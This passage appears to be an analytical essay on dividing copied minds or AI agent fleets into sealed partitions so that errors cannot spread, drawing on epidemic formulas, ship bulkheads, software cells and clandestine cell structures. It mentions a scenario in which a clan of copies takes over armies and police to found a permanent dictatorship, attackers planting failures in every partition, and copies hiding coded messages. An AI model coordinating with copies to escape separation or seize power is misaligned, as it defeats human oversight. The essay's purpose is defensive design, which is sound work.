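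Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values take a lot of effort to maintain in large groups and may not improve coordination very much. Minds that adapt to different jobs may also develop different values, and these differences could be hard to find and remove. A group that keeps going back to one saved copy avoids this problem but loses innovation, because there may be no easy way to combine what specialised copies have learned in a single mind. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits with fewer resources. He accepts that emulated minds with the same training would coordinate somewhat better, but sees no reason to expect this to produce groups on the scale of a whole civilisation.

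The disagreement is mainly about whether a clan can keep its copies alike without losing too much of what they learn. Hanson's objection is strong for long careers but weaker for short, repetitive tasks. AI sessions already resemble Shulman's short-lived workers, and they have the drawback Hanson describes, because each starts without the lessons of the last unless notes or training preserve them.

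Firebreaks would make it harder for copies to act together on their shared values, but would not remove those values, which come from the copies' common origin. For example, two offices that both want the firm to prosper may still promise the same specialist to different clients on the same day. But useful coordination doesn't always need open channels. Shulman suggests that rival powers could enforce treaties with joint teams of ems, who would watch for violations and send only short, public messages so that they could not hide codes.

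Poor coordination within a clan can benefit people outside it. Shulman warns that a superorganism could staff an entire army and police force with copies who share the same loyalties, and use them to create a permanent dictatorship. It might also accept a war in which 90 percent of its members died, if it could replace them afterwards. Firebreaks would make it harder for such a group to plan in secret, though copies with the same values could still respond in the same way to a public event. The clan would be harmed most by the firebreaks, so its owner would probably choose weaker ones than outsiders would want. Shulman also thinks superorganisms could help enforce agreements on dangerous technology, and firebreaks would reduce that benefit to outsiders.

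### The copies' own interest in contact

An em accountant may also want contact with other copies for reasons unrelated to the firm's output. Two copies who diverged last month share nearly every memory and may be closer than any two friends, so separation could hurt them as it would hurt people. Shulman gives another reason they might care about each other. If an em creates two copies and cares equally about both, her wishes are best served if they also care equally about one another. She might therefore choose training that strengthens their bond, and a firebreak would then separate copies she had deliberately made close.

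This would matter more to some ems than to others. Hanson expects ems to avoid social gatherings with members of their own clan, so an em might miss friends from other clans more than she would miss her copies. If those friends work in her partition, moving her to another could harm her more than cutting her off from her copies. A barrier could also protect her from a colleague's false belief or despair, and she might be glad of it as long as she could still hear from the people who matter to her.

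Hanson points out that ems can agree to the terms of their lives before anyone copies them. An em could agree to limits on contact in the same way, and every copy would remember agreeing. The agreement would be better if she didn't know which copy would get the lonelier post. Even so, a copy who has spent ten years behind a firebreak may reasonably want something different from what she wanted when she agreed. The firm could allow personal letters after a delay, or let copies move between offices at set times, but even a personal letter could spread an error such as the wrong rule about cars.

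It is much less clear whether current AI models have interests of this kind. He and colleagues measured how much their agents earned, and Peigné and colleagues measured what their agents would agree to do. Neither experiment tested whether contact was good for the agents themselves.

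## How large a partition should be

A partition is the best size when adding one more copy would increase the harm from contagion as much as the benefit from shared learning. The derivation below is new, and its figures are invented for illustration.

### A formula for sealed partitions

Suppose a firm divides its accountants into sealed partitions of n copies each. Each copy comes up with a wrong rule r times a year on average, so a partition has rn starting failures a year. A starting failure leads to a large outbreak with probability S, the solution of the final-size equation, and the outbreak then reaches a share S of the partition. The average damage per starting failure is therefore S × Sn, or S²n copies. Nagaraj and Lee mention the same S² term in the proof of their segmentation theorem, but they set it aside because they want to know how bad an outbreak is once it happens, while a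 firm that adds up its losses over many years needs the average.

If each disabled copy loses k years of output, the partition loses rn × S²n × k years of output every year. Dividing by n gives the yearly loss per copy:

loss per copy = r·S²·n·k

Outbreaks that die out early add a little to this, but they add about the same amount at every partition size, so they hardly affect the choice of size. Common-cause failures don't affect it either.

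For the gain, suppose that each doubling of the partition adds the same amount to a copy's output. The gain per copy is then a·ln(n), where ln is the natural logarithm and a sets how much sharing is worth. Adding one copy to the partition raises everyone's gain by about a/n and everyone's loss by r·S²·k. The two are equal when

n = a / (r·S²·k)

Suppose a is 0.01, so each doubling of partition size adds about 0.7 percent of a copy's yearly output. Suppose also that r is 0.00001, or one starting failure per copy every 100,000 years, and that k is 0.1, or about five weeks of lost work. With b = 2, as in the earlier examples, S is about 80 percent and S² is 0.635. The best size is then about 15,700 copies. A partition that size would have a large outbreak about once every eight years, each disabling about 12,500 copies. Sharing would add 9.7 percent to the firm's output, and contagion would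 take away 1 percent.

The formula does not include the total population. A clan of a million would need about 64 partitions and a clan of a billion about 64,000, all of the same size. The firm with 10,000 accountants is smaller than one partition, so on these figures it should not divide them.

The best partition size doesn't depend on the clan's population only because every new copy brings its own risk. If all the danger came instead from one outside attacker who corrupted one copy a year, however many there were, the rate of corruption per copy would fall as the clan grew. The best partition would then be a fixed share of the clan, about 16 percent with the other figures unchanged, so a clan of any size would need about six partitions.

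The formula also implies that, at the best size, the yearly loss per copy equals a, whatever the values of r and k. If better training made initial failures ten times rarer, the best partition size would be ten times larger. With partitions of that size, the firm would still lose 1 percent of its output to contagion, in outbreaks a tenth as common and ten times as big. The firm would be better off because its copies would share more, but people who depend on it might prefer the smaller outbreaks.

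### Sensitivity to the failure figures

The best size is proportional to a and inversely proportional to r and k, and nobody knows any of these values for a real clan. The earlier example of 10,000 copies with ten starting failures a day implies an r of about 0.25 over a year of 250 working days. If each failure still wasted five weeks of work, the best partition would be smaller than one copy, so the copies should share nothing. If each failure wasted only an hour of work, the best size would be about 130, so quick correction can make up for a high rate of mistakes.

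The best size also depends on the reproduction number, b. When b is below 1, the formula sets no upper limit. The best size is about 100,000 at b = 1.2, 15,700 at b = 2, and 11,300 at b = 3. Lowering b from 2 to 1.2 would allow partitions more than six times as large, while raising it to 3 would make fairly little difference. Wu and colleagues note that repeated contacts, limited capacity and rules that block some actions can shift the threshold.

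It is safer to make partitions too small than too large, because the damage from contagion grows in proportion to a partition's size, while the gain from sharing grows slowly. On the figures above, partitions ten times too large would reduce the firm's output by 6.7 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for partitions ten times too small.

Uncertainty about r is another reason to choose smaller partitions. Suppose the firm thinks r is equally likely to be one in a million or one in ten thousand. The expected loss depends on the arithmetic mean of the two rates, about one in 20,000, which gives a best size of about 3,100. Using the geometric mean, one in 100,000, would give 15,700, which is too large. The firm probably couldn't settle the question by waiting, because at a rate of one in 100,000, a clan of 100,000 copies has a 37 percent chance of having no starting failure in a year.

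### Sensitivity to the value of sharing

The logarithm assumes that sharing never stops paying, so that going from 10,000 colleagues to 20,000 helps as much as going from 10 to 20. This may be too generous for copies of one accountant, who soon run out of different things to tell each other. Suppose the gain is a(1 − 1/√n) instead. It rises quickly at first and can never exceed a. The best size is then

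n = (a / (2·r·S²·k))^(2/3)

which comes to about 400 with the same figures, a fortieth of the earlier answer.

Part of this difference comes from the total value of sharing. With a = 0.01, the second curve caps the gain at 1 percent of output, whereas the logarithm gives almost 10 percent at its best size. If the cap is 10 percent, both curves give nearly the same gain at 15,700 copies, but the second still has its best size at about 1,800. The table shows how the two curves compare at different rates of starting failures:

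| Starting failures per copy per year | Best size if every doubling adds the same | Best size if the gain levels off at 10% | Best size if the gain levels off at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 157,000 | 8,500 | 1,800 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15,700 | 1,800 | 400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,570 | 400 | 85 |

Choosing the wrong curve matters less than the wide range of partition sizes suggests. With r at one in 100,000, a firm that chose partitions of 1,800 copies when the logarithmic curve was right would lose about 1.3 percent of its output. If it chose 15,700 when the gain levelled off at 10 percent, it would lose about 0.7 percent. The experiments on shared learning don't show which curve is more accurate, because none of them measured how the value of contact changes in groups of hundreds or thousands of copies. An operator could test this by running the same work in partitions of 100, 1,000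 and 10,000.

A third possibility is that the gain grows in proportion to the number of colleagues. Under the formula, each extra copy then adds the same gain and the same loss, so either the whole clan should join together or every copy should work alone. *Network Formation under Random Attack and Probabilistic Spread* (2019) studies a game with this kind of gain. Each member of a network chooses its own links and benefits from everyone it can reach, and then an attacker strikes one member at random. In every stable outcome except trivial ones, at least a third of all members are connected to each other. In networks that are hard to cut apart, almost any attack either kills nearly everyone or spares nearly everyone.

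In research on banks, the best number of links also depends on the assumptions. The survey *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020) describes a model in which having no links is best if large shocks are likely, and linking every bank to every other is best if most shocks are small. For other mixtures of shocks, an intermediate number of links can be best. The parallel with copied minds is only partial, because a link between banks can spread a loss thinly enough for each to absorb its part. An accountant who passes on a wrong rule to another copy still has it herself, so contact between copies doesn't dilute the failure. Contact can help only if the copies notice the mistake and correct one another.

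### Losses that nobody can reverse

The calculations so far treat one outbreak of 10,000 copies as no worse than ten outbreaks of 1,000. This is reasonable if the copies lose a few weeks of work and then carry on, but some losses are permanent. Suppose the tax authority would close the firm for good if more than 2,000 of its accountants were using a wrong rule at the same time. The firm should then put no more than 2,000 copies in a partition, however much they would gain from a larger one. On the logarithmic curve, this limit reduces the firm's output by about 1.2 percent. If the gain levels off at 10 percent, the limit doesn't reduce output, because the best size is already below 2,000.

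A partition of 2,500 would be too large, even though it would lose only about 2,000 copies in a typical large outbreak. Outbreaks vary, and about half of them would exceed the limit. S is also only an estimate, whereas the firm can count the copies in a sealed partition.

The limit is harder to stay within if it applies to the whole clan, because several partitions can fail at the same time. With the original figures, a clan of a million copies has about eight large outbreaks a year, each lasting five weeks, whatever the size of its partitions. Two or more would be under way about a fifth of the time. With partitions of 2,000, this would often take the clan past the limit, since each outbreak disables about 1,600 copies. With partitions of 500, exceeding the limit would take at least five simultaneous outbreaks, which would happen only about 0.1 percent of the time. But a clan of ten million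 would have eight outbreaks under way on average, which would disable about 3,200 copies even with partitions of 500. The total population therefore matters when the limit is a fixed number of copies, although it made no difference to the average loss.

This estimate also assumes that starting failures are independent. Wu and colleagues point out that shared prompts, common model versions and simultaneous heavy loads can make failures occur in clusters. Ten partitions failing on the same day add as much to the firm's average loss as ten failing on different days, but they are more likely to exceed a limit on simultaneous losses. Nagaraj and Lee note that an attacker who plants a starting failure in every partition can do as much harm as if the fleet were undivided.

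Pressure can have a similar effect without an attacker. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's models, each agent takes on a fraction λ of the average harm among its peers, which multiplies the harm from ordinary mistakes by 1/(1 − λ). For example, if copies rely on each other more before a deadline and λ rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the multiplier doubles from 1.25 to 2.5 throughout the fleet. Losses across the fleet then rise and fall together, even if the original mistakes are unrelated. Nagaraj and Lee show that dividing the fleet into more groups evens out its losses, provided that the groups come under pressure at different times. This would help a firm whose offices worked in countries with different tax deadlines, but not one whose accountants all faced the same deadline.

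If every copy reads the notes of every other copy in its partition, smaller partitions mean fewer contacts per copy, and b is roughly qn. A firm that could not tolerate any large outbreak should therefore keep its partitions well below 1/q copies, which is 1,000 if q is 0.1 percent.

Disabled copies are often replaceable, so the permanent harm is more likely to fall on others, for example when a copy sends away a client's savings or publishes a secret. Nagaraj and Lee prove that in their model, controls that act only after such a step cannot reduce the harm. When a common trigger causes the harm, the amount it adds in the worst cases is proportional to g(1 − c), where g is the share of agents exposed to the trigger and c is the strength of prevention. This expression doesn't include partition size, and it implies that exposing half as many agents helps as much as preventing half the harm.

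### Smaller partitions where failures start more often

So far every copy has had the same r, but some jobs probably produce more starting failures than others. An accountant who reads letters from strangers will meet more misleading claims than one who runs the same payroll every month. The best-known treatment of uneven risks is a model forest that Carlson and Doyle introduced in *Highly optimized tolerance* (1999). The title is their term for systems designed or evolved to perform well despite particular dangers.

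The forest is a square grid, and each cell either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands somewhere and burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees after the fire. If trees stand at random, the yield rises with the number of trees until most of them join into one giant cluster. It then falls, because each fire can destroy so much. The average loss to the giant cluster is the square of its share of the grid, for the same reason that S² appears in the formula for copies. Arranging the empty cells into firebreaks can make the yield much higher. In a shorter paper, also called *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle added trees to a grid of 32 by 32 cells one at a time, always in the place that gave the highest expected yield, and reached yields above 90 percent.

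If sparks are equally likely everywhere, the best layout has patches of equal size. If sparks are more likely in one corner, that corner should have many small patches and the safer areas should have a few large ones. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derive the exact rule. Let p be the density of sparks at some place and s the area of the patch around it, in a forest of total area 1. The expected loss per unit of area there is ps. The length of firebreak around a patch grows with √s, so the cost of firebreaks per unit of area is 2f/√s, where f depends on their price and the shape of the patches. The forester wants to minimise the total:

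ps + 2f/√s

Making the patch slightly larger raises the first term by p and lowers the second by f/s^(3/2) for each unit of area. These balance at

s = (f/p)^(2/3)

Patches should be a quarter as large where sparks are eight times as likely. These patches still lose twice as much to fire per unit of area, because the extra firebreaks needed to make them smaller would cost more than the trees they saved.

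The forest's rule has the same form as the one for copies whose gain levels off, even though copies don't live on a plane and a firebreak between two offices takes up no land. The rules match because in both cases the loss from division is inversely proportional to the square root of the partition size. Newman and colleagues also solve the problem for a forest with any number of dimensions d, where the exponent is d/(d + 1). As d grows, the exponent approaches 1, which gives the rule for the logarithmic gain. Partition size is then inversely proportional to r, so a job with eight times as many starting failures needs partitions an eighth as large.

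Suppose half the firm's copies have an r of one in a million and the other half have an r of one in ten thousand. With the logarithmic gain, if all partitions are the same size, the best size is about 3,100 copies, and sharing would add 7.0 percent to output after losses from contagion. Partitions of 157,000 copies for the safer jobs and 1,570 for the riskier ones would raise the net gain to 8.7 percent, assuming copies learn as much from colleagues in the same line of work as from a mixture.

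### Layouts that fit the wrong danger

Such a layout is vulnerable because it depends on failures starting where the designer expected. Suppose the safer half of the firm takes on a new kind of work and its rate of starting failures rises tenfold, to one in 100,000. Those copies are in partitions of 157,000, so their loss to contagion would rise from 1 percent of output to 10 percent. If every partition had held 3,100 copies, the loss would have risen from 0.02 percent to 0.2 percent. A single large outbreak among the safer jobs would also disable about 125,000 copies.

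Carlson and Doyle treat this fragility as a defining feature of the systems they describe. If sparks fall evenly on a forest designed for a concentrated pattern, large fires become more common than small ones. A tree in the wrong place can also carry fire through a firebreak into the next patch. A designer can allow for such flaws, or for several sparks at once, by accepting a somewhat lower yield.

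Newman and colleagues found that this kind of caution need not lower the average yield much. They argue that maximising the average yield allows too many disasters, even with perfect firebreaks and an accurate forecast of the sparks. Their alternative gives extra weight to large losses. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the average yield fell from 90.4 percent to 90.0 percent with moderate caution and 88.8 percent with more, but the risk of losing the entire forest disappeared. The largest patches were also much smaller, and Newman and colleagues expect this to limit the damage from broken firebreaks and unexpected sparks, though they did not test it. They add that caution could reduce yield more in other models. For a clan, the equivalent would be a maximum partition size that applied even to the jobs that seemed safest.

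The model has also been criticized for its predictions about fire sizes. Carlson and Doyle wanted to explain why many systems show a power law, a pattern in which the number of events falls by the same factor each time the size is multiplied by a given amount. The version that Newman and colleagues solved predicts that fires at least four times as large should be an eighth as common, but in records of real forest fires they are about half as common. Manning, Carlson and Doyle later compared three versions of the model in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*. They found that a version with scarce firebreaks matches the wildfire data, while the one that Newman and colleagues solved applies when firebreaks are plentiful. They also describe a fault in the original grid model, where firebreaks take up a smaller and smaller share of the forest as the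 grid grows, so that protection uses almost none of the land.

*Re-inventing Willis* makes a different objection, that Carlson and Doyle had to assume other power laws to produce theirs. This weakens the model as an explanation of fire sizes but matters less for designing partitions, because the versions that Manning and colleagues compare all put more barriers where sparks are more likely. The exact exponent is less reliable, especially for a clan with only a few large partitions, since each may contain jobs with very different risks. Carlson and Doyle say that their forest is at best remotely connected with forest management.

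Another criticism is that most large systems have no single designer, as Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues point out in *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011). They divided a grid of 128 by 128 cells among different numbers of owners, from one to 16,384, and let each owner plant trees in its own interest. When planting cost nothing, the total yield fell only slightly with up to about 250 owners, but it was close to zero with 4,096. Owners with medium-sized plots built extra firebreaks against fires from badly protected neighbours, so the forest had fewer trees than under a single designer. When every cell had its own owner, almost every owner planted a tree, because each considered only the risk to its own.

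As the number of owners rose, the firebreaks matched the expected sparks less closely, which made the forest less fragile when sparks landed elsewhere. Vorobeychik and colleagues found that forests with an intermediate number of owners could handle the expected sparks well without being very fragile to others. A firm might get a similar benefit by letting each office manager decide how far to open her office to the rest. But a manager who counted only her own office's losses would ignore the harm her copies' mistakes did elsewhere, so the firm would still need to limit the size of any group of connected offices.

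## Watertight bulkheads on ships and their use in software

The partition sizes worked out above mostly assume that failures never cross a firebreak. Naval architects can't assume that their own barriers always hold, and they have more than a century of accidents to learn from. Their barriers are bulkheads, upright walls that divide a ship's hull into watertight compartments so that a hole in one doesn't flood the rest.

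### How designers space the bulkheads

The older design method starts from the floodable length. At any point along the ship, this is the length of the longest compartment centred there that could flood without sinking the ship past a safety line just below the deck where the bulkheads end. The Irish Statute Book's *Merchant Shipping (Passenger Ships) Rules 2020* still include a rule on floodable length.

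Suppose the floodable length is 60 metres throughout the middle of a ship. With bulkheads 60 metres apart, the ship can survive the flooding of any one compartment. But a collision at a bulkhead opens the compartments on both sides of it. To survive that, any two neighbouring compartments must fit within 60 metres, so the bulkheads can be at most 30 metres apart. The same arithmetic applies to the accounting firm that would have to close if more than 2,000 of its copies failed at once. It could have offices of 2,000 copies if only one office ever fails at a time, but to survive two failing at once, it would have to limit each office to 1,000.

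This method gives a pass or a fail and ignores how likely each kind of damage is. The current rules in SOLAS, the main international treaty on safety at sea, use probabilities instead. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets out the reasoning in IMO's *Revised Explanatory Notes to the SOLAS Chapter II-1 Subdivision and Damage Stability*. The designer lists the damage cases, each of which is a compartment or a group of neighbouring compartments that a collision could flood. For each case i, pᵢ is the probability that the damage floods exactly those spaces, and sᵢ is the probability that the ship then survives. The attained subdivision index A adds these up:

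A = Σ pᵢsᵢ

The ship passes if A is at least as large as the required index, R. Here is an invented example of a ship with two compartments and therefore three damage cases:

| Compartments flooded | Probability (p) | Chance of survival (s) | p × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| After only | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Total (A) | 1.00 | | 0.75 |

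If R is 0.80, this ship fails. If the ship were certain to survive flooding of the after compartment, A would rise to 0.82, which is enough. Tripling its chance of surviving the worst case would raise A only to 0.79. For a real ship, the designer repeats the calculation at deep, partial and light draughts, and IMO weights the results 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

The value of R depends on what is at stake. For new passenger ships since 2020, it depends only on the number of people on board and no longer on the ship's length, according to *SOLAS 2020* (2021) by the Italian classification society RINA. It is constant for ships with fewer than 400 people on board.

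A firm could calculate the same index for a clan, with pᵢ as the probability that a given set of offices fails and sᵢ as the probability that the firm can carry on without them. But IMO bases its probabilities on records of real collisions, and nobody has comparable records for copied minds. Even for ships, IMO describes the index as a comparative measure, because there isn't enough data for an exact calculation. An index for a clan could help a firm choose between two layouts under the same assumptions, but it couldn't show that either was safe.

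A is an average, so it can also be high for a ship with a fatal weakness. If flooding one small compartment would always sink the ship, but only 5 percent of collisions flood it, A could still be 0.95. IMO therefore also requires passenger ships to pass a fixed test for minor damage, so that no part of the hull is unacceptably vulnerable. An equivalent rule for the firm would require it to survive the loss of any single office, however unlikely that loss seems.

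Collisions flood neighbouring compartments, which limits the combinations that can flood together. A ship with 16 compartments in a row has only 15 neighbouring pairs, whereas a firm with 16 offices has 120 pairs that could fail together. The firm can reduce that number by limiting which offices are linked. If each office exchanges memos only with the next one in line, a failure that crosses a single firebreak can produce only 15 of the 120 pairs. Unrelated failures could still strike any two offices.

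A ship can capsize with plenty of buoyancy left if the water is all on one side, so some designs let water flow into an undamaged space to bring the ship upright. A firm that puts all its payroll accountants in one partition runs a similar risk, because losing even a small share of its copies could leave it unable to pay anyone. The earlier argument for giving riskier jobs smaller partitions therefore needs the condition that every essential job be spread over at least two partitions.

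### How water passed the Titanic's bulkheads

The British liner Titanic hit an iceberg on her first voyage in April 1912 and sank in less than three hours. She had 15 watertight bulkheads. According to the chapter *Structure* of the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, the designers placed them so that she would float with any two adjoining compartments flooded. The deck at the top of the bulkheads would be at least two and a half feet above the water.

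In the inquiry's *Observations*, the commissioner concludes that the Titanic would have stayed afloat with the first four compartments at the bow flooded, but not with the fifth, boiler room 6, flooded as well. The iceberg opened six compartments, though the leak in the sixth, boiler room 5, was only about as strong as the flow from a deck hose, and the commissioner thought it made little difference. Water entered the other five much faster than the pumps could remove it and rose to about 14 feet above the keel within ten minutes.

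As the bow sank, the tops of the forward bulkheads sank with it. The bulkhead behind boiler room 6 ended at E deck, which was normally at least 11 feet above the waterline. The water probably reached the top in about an hour and flowed over into boiler room 5. The weight of this water pulled the ship lower until water flowed over the next bulkhead into boiler room 4, and so on towards the stern. The inquiry's *Gradual Effect of the Damage* describes how the sea also came in from above, filling the foremost compartment through a hatch in the deck once the bow was under water. Similarly, a wrong rule that a firm keeps out of its memos might still arrive through a shared tool.

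The bulkheads were high enough to contain the water when two compartments flooded, but not five. Each compartment that fills makes the water rise further, and a bulkhead must be as high as the water will reach. Firebreaks between copies can also be overwhelmed when a failure elsewhere increases the load on them. Suppose one person checks the memos that pass between two offices. She can read 100 a day, misses one wrong rule in twenty, and normally receives 60 memos. Then one office fails and sends 400 memos in a day, all containing the same wrong rule. If the memos she has no time to read go through unchecked, 305 of the 400 get past her, or 76 percent. If they are held until she has read them, only about five get through that day, but urgent messages are delayed in the same queue. An operator should therefore test a firebreak at the volume of traffic it would face after another partition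 had failed.

It is less certain that higher bulkheads would have saved the Titanic. The inquiry's *Effect of Additional Subdivision on Flotation* concludes that she would have floated if the bulkhead behind boiler room 5 had reached C deck, two decks higher, provided that only the compartments known to be damaged had flooded. Maltin (2019) argues in *If the bulkheads of Titanic's watertight compartments had been higher* that she would have sunk even if the bulkheads had reached the top of the ship, citing evidence from Edward Wilding, one of her designers. Chirnside's *Would Higher Watertight Bulkheads Have Saved Titanic?* points to evidence that boiler room 4 was also taking on water. The inquiry heard of a small amount there after an hour and 40 minutes but doubted that the iceberg had damaged that room.

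The number of barriers was a poor measure of safety. *Powers of the Board re Design of Vessels* notes that the Board of Trade, which regulated British shipping, could require no more than four watertight bulkheads. The Titanic had almost four times as many and still sank. The International Maritime Organization now bases bulkhead height on the expected flooding. On passenger ships built since 2009, bulkheads must reach a deck from which people can still escape at every stage of flooding in the specified damage cases.

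### Doors, pipes and other openings

People have to move about a ship, so most of the Titanic's bulkheads had doors. The 12 lowest doors could close automatically or be closed by a switch on the bridge. The inquiry found that they closed in good time and that closing them had no appreciable effect on the sinking. It thought that leaving them open might have kept the ship afloat slightly longer, because water flowing towards the stern would have held the bow up. This advantage doesn't apply to copied minds, because a wrong rule doesn't weaken as it spreads.

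The door of a coal bunker in boiler room 5 is better evidence of the danger. Somebody closed it while water was entering the bunker. It held for about an hour, then burst because it was weaker than the wall around it. The inquiry warned that watertight doors could be vital in other accidents and wanted a committee of experts to decide which bulkheads should have no doors.

IMO now calls openings "the most critical factor" in avoiding an inaccurate index. If the final waterline would cover the edge of an opening through which water could spread, the designer may include the extra flooding in the calculation, but must also calculate the chance of survival without it and use the lower figure. In a ship up to 150 metres long, designers may treat leakage through pipes as minor only if the pipes between two compartments have a total cross-section of at most 710 square millimetres, about that of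 a single pipe three centimetres wide.

The limit applies to the total because many small openings can do as much harm as a large one. Suppose each cross-link out of an office has a 1 percent chance of spreading a wrong rule to the rest of the firm. Approving one cross-link adds very little risk. But after a manager has approved 30, each for a good reason, the chance that at least one spreads the rule is 26 percent, and after 100 it is 63 percent. A firm that judges each request separately can easily end up with a barrier that hardly works. A fixed allowance for each pair of offices would force the manager to close an old cross-link before opening a new one once the allowance was used up.

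### Bulkheads and cells in software

Software engineers have borrowed the idea and the name. In Microsoft's *Bulkhead pattern*, an application keeps its resources in separate pools so that a failure in one leaves the others working. Suppose a travel website has 100 connections for contacting airlines, hotels and other services. If the hotel service stops answering, requests waiting for it could take up all 100, and customers couldn't book flights either. If hotel requests can use only 20, the other 80 stay available. The drawback is that the website can't use those 20 for flights, even during a rush.

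Cell-based architecture divides the whole service into cells. *What is a cell-based architecture?*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, also traces the idea to ships. Each cell is a complete installation of the service that handles its own share of the customers, and a router shared by all the cells sends each customer to the right one. If a cell breaks down, its customers lose the service, but other customers usually notice nothing.

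Choosing a cell size in software involves much the same tradeoffs as choosing a partition size for a clan. According to AWS (2025), small cells limit the damage from each failure and are easier to test and deploy, but running many of them is complex. Large cells cost less for the work they do and have room for big customers. AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?* recommends growing by adding more cells, so that the load on each stays bounded. This agrees with the earlier result that, when every copy brings its own risk, the best partition size doesn't depend on the clan's population. Testing is another reason to fix the size, because a firm can try out an office of 1,000 accountants at full load before relying on it, but can't do this with a clan of a billion.

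The shared router is the weak point. Suppose each of ten cells is down 0.1 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are down at once is negligible. But if the router is also down 0.1 percent of the time, every customer loses the service for almost nine hours a year. AWS calls the router a single point of failure and advises engineers to keep it "thin, simple, and highly responsive". AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) warns that complicated rules for assigning work merely move the problem to the service that applies them. It adds that cells that call one another become interdependent, which removes some of the benefit of dividing them.

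A firm of copied accountants also needs a router, something that decides which office gets each client. If another copy did this job by reading every client's letters and picking the most suitable office, she would be in contact with every client and every office, and a wrong rule in her covering notes could reach the whole firm. A table that assigns clients by number would match them less well, but it can't pick up a false belief and pass it on to the offices.

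### Shuffle sharding

Engineers can reduce the damage further by letting groups of servers overlap. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* describes this technique, which AWS uses in Route 53, its service for looking up internet addresses. The technique helps when one customer's request crashes any server that tries to handle it.

Suppose there are eight servers and each customer can use two of them. If the servers form four fixed pairs, a harmful customer crashes one pair, and everybody assigned to that pair loses the service. That is a quarter of all customers. With shuffle sharding, each customer gets a pair drawn from all the possible combinations of two servers. There are (8 × 7)/2 = 28 of these. If a harmful customer crashes both of its servers, the other customers are affected as follows:

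| Servers shared with the harmful customer | Number of pairs | Share of other customers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 3.6% | No service |
| One | 12 | 42.9% | One server left |
| None | 15 | 53.6% | None |

The same two servers crash in either case, but the share of customers with no service falls from 25 percent to less than 4. This share shrinks as the system grows. With 100 servers in groups of five, there are about 75 million combinations, so two customers would rarely have the same five.

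The 43 percent with one server left are safe only if their software tries the second server and that server can handle the extra work. A 2021 talk at the engineering conference Conf42 makes this point about fixed pairs, which lose half their capacity when one server fails. Shuffle sharding is also less effective against several harmful customers than against one. If two of them crash four different servers, 21 percent of the others lose the service, compared with 50 percent under fixed pairs. If every customer sends the harmful request, as when all the firm's clients receive the same confusing new tax form, all eight servers fail no matter how the firm assigns customers to them.

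### Why overlapping groups help contagion

Shuffle sharding works because a crashed server doesn't crash the others. Suppose instead that a failed server corrupts its customers' files, and that any server that opens one of those files also fails. With fixed pairs, the failure can reach only one more server, because the pairs don't share servers. Shuffled pairs can overlap, which lets the failure spread from one pair to another. Seven customers are enough to connect all eight servers if their pairs form a chain.

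Newman's percolation method shows how quickly the risk of a large outbreak grows with the number of customers. In a system of 1,000 servers where each customer uses a random pair, every customer creates a link between two servers. If a failure always crosses these links, outbreaks stay small with 400 customers, when each server has an average of 0.8 links. With 1,000 customers, the average is two links, and a single cluster contains about 80 percent of the servers. If the failure crosses only one link in ten, large outbreaks still become possible above just 5,000 customers, or an average of ten links per server. With fixed pairs, an outbreak never reaches more than two servers, however many customers there are.

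Teams of copies behave in the same way. Suppose the firm's accountants work in teams of ten, and a wrong rule always spreads through a whole team. If nobody belongs to two teams, the rule stops at ten copies, but an accountant who sits on two teams can carry it from one to the other. The rule can spread widely once a team that gets it from one shared member has, on average, more than one other shared member to pass it on. In teams of ten, this happens when more than about one seat in nine belongs to somebody on two teams. A firm could easily pass this threshold without noticing by lending a couple of members of each team to another.

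A firm could still use shuffle sharding against clients who send misleading letters, by assigning each client to a different pair of offices. But unlike a crashed server, which stops answering, an accountant with a wrong rule keeps filing returns, so the client would not know when to turn to the second office. Both offices would have to prepare the return and compare their answers, at roughly twice the cost. The second office would also have to work from the client's original letters, because if it read the first office's notes, the client's file would become a cross-link.

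## Compartments and cells in intelligence services and clandestine groups

Intelligence services and underground movements divide their members and try to limit what each one knows, so that a member who is arrested or changes sides can betray little. But this means that two members who each hold half of an answer may never find out about each other.

### What one member can reveal

Under the need-to-know rule, an officer may read a secret only if she has the right security clearance and needs that secret for her work. In compartmented access, the service applies this rule by putting everything about one operation or source into a compartment and listing the people who may see it. An officer on two lists can therefore betray only those two compartments.

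A cell hides people in the same way. Its members know one another, and one of them has a single outside contact. Louis Auguste Blanqui, a nineteenth-century French socialist, was among the first to organise conspiracies like this. Cells in the Italian resistance during the Second World War often had only two or three members. *Network Detection Theory and Performance* (2013) describes groups that plant improvised bombs as loosely connected cells with separate functions, such as finance, logistics and propaganda.

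Suppose an underground movement has 100 members in 20 cells of five. In each cell, an ordinary member can name four others, and the one member with an outside contact can name five. Without cells, any member might be able to name all 99 others. But the outside contact can lead the police to a second cell, and someone there can lead them to a third, so the limit holds only if the others hear of the arrest in time to break off contact. People who must see across the divisions, such as directors and the administrators of shared computers, are also a weak point.

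### Scoring a network on secrecy and communication

Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, looked for the shapes that best balance secrecy against ease of communication. Chuang and D'Orsogna (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism*, set out the formulas. The communication score I is 1 divided by the average number of steps between two members. It is 1 if everybody can talk to everybody else directly, and lower if messages have to pass through other people. The secrecy score S is the share of the network that can expect to stay hidden after the authorities detect one member:

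S = Σ αᵢuᵢ

Here αᵢ is the probability that member i is the one the authorities detect, and uᵢ is the share of the network that then stays hidden. If the network has n members, member i has dᵢ contacts, and the authorities trace each contact with probability p, then uᵢ = (n − 1 − p·dᵢ)/n. The best network has the highest product of I and S.

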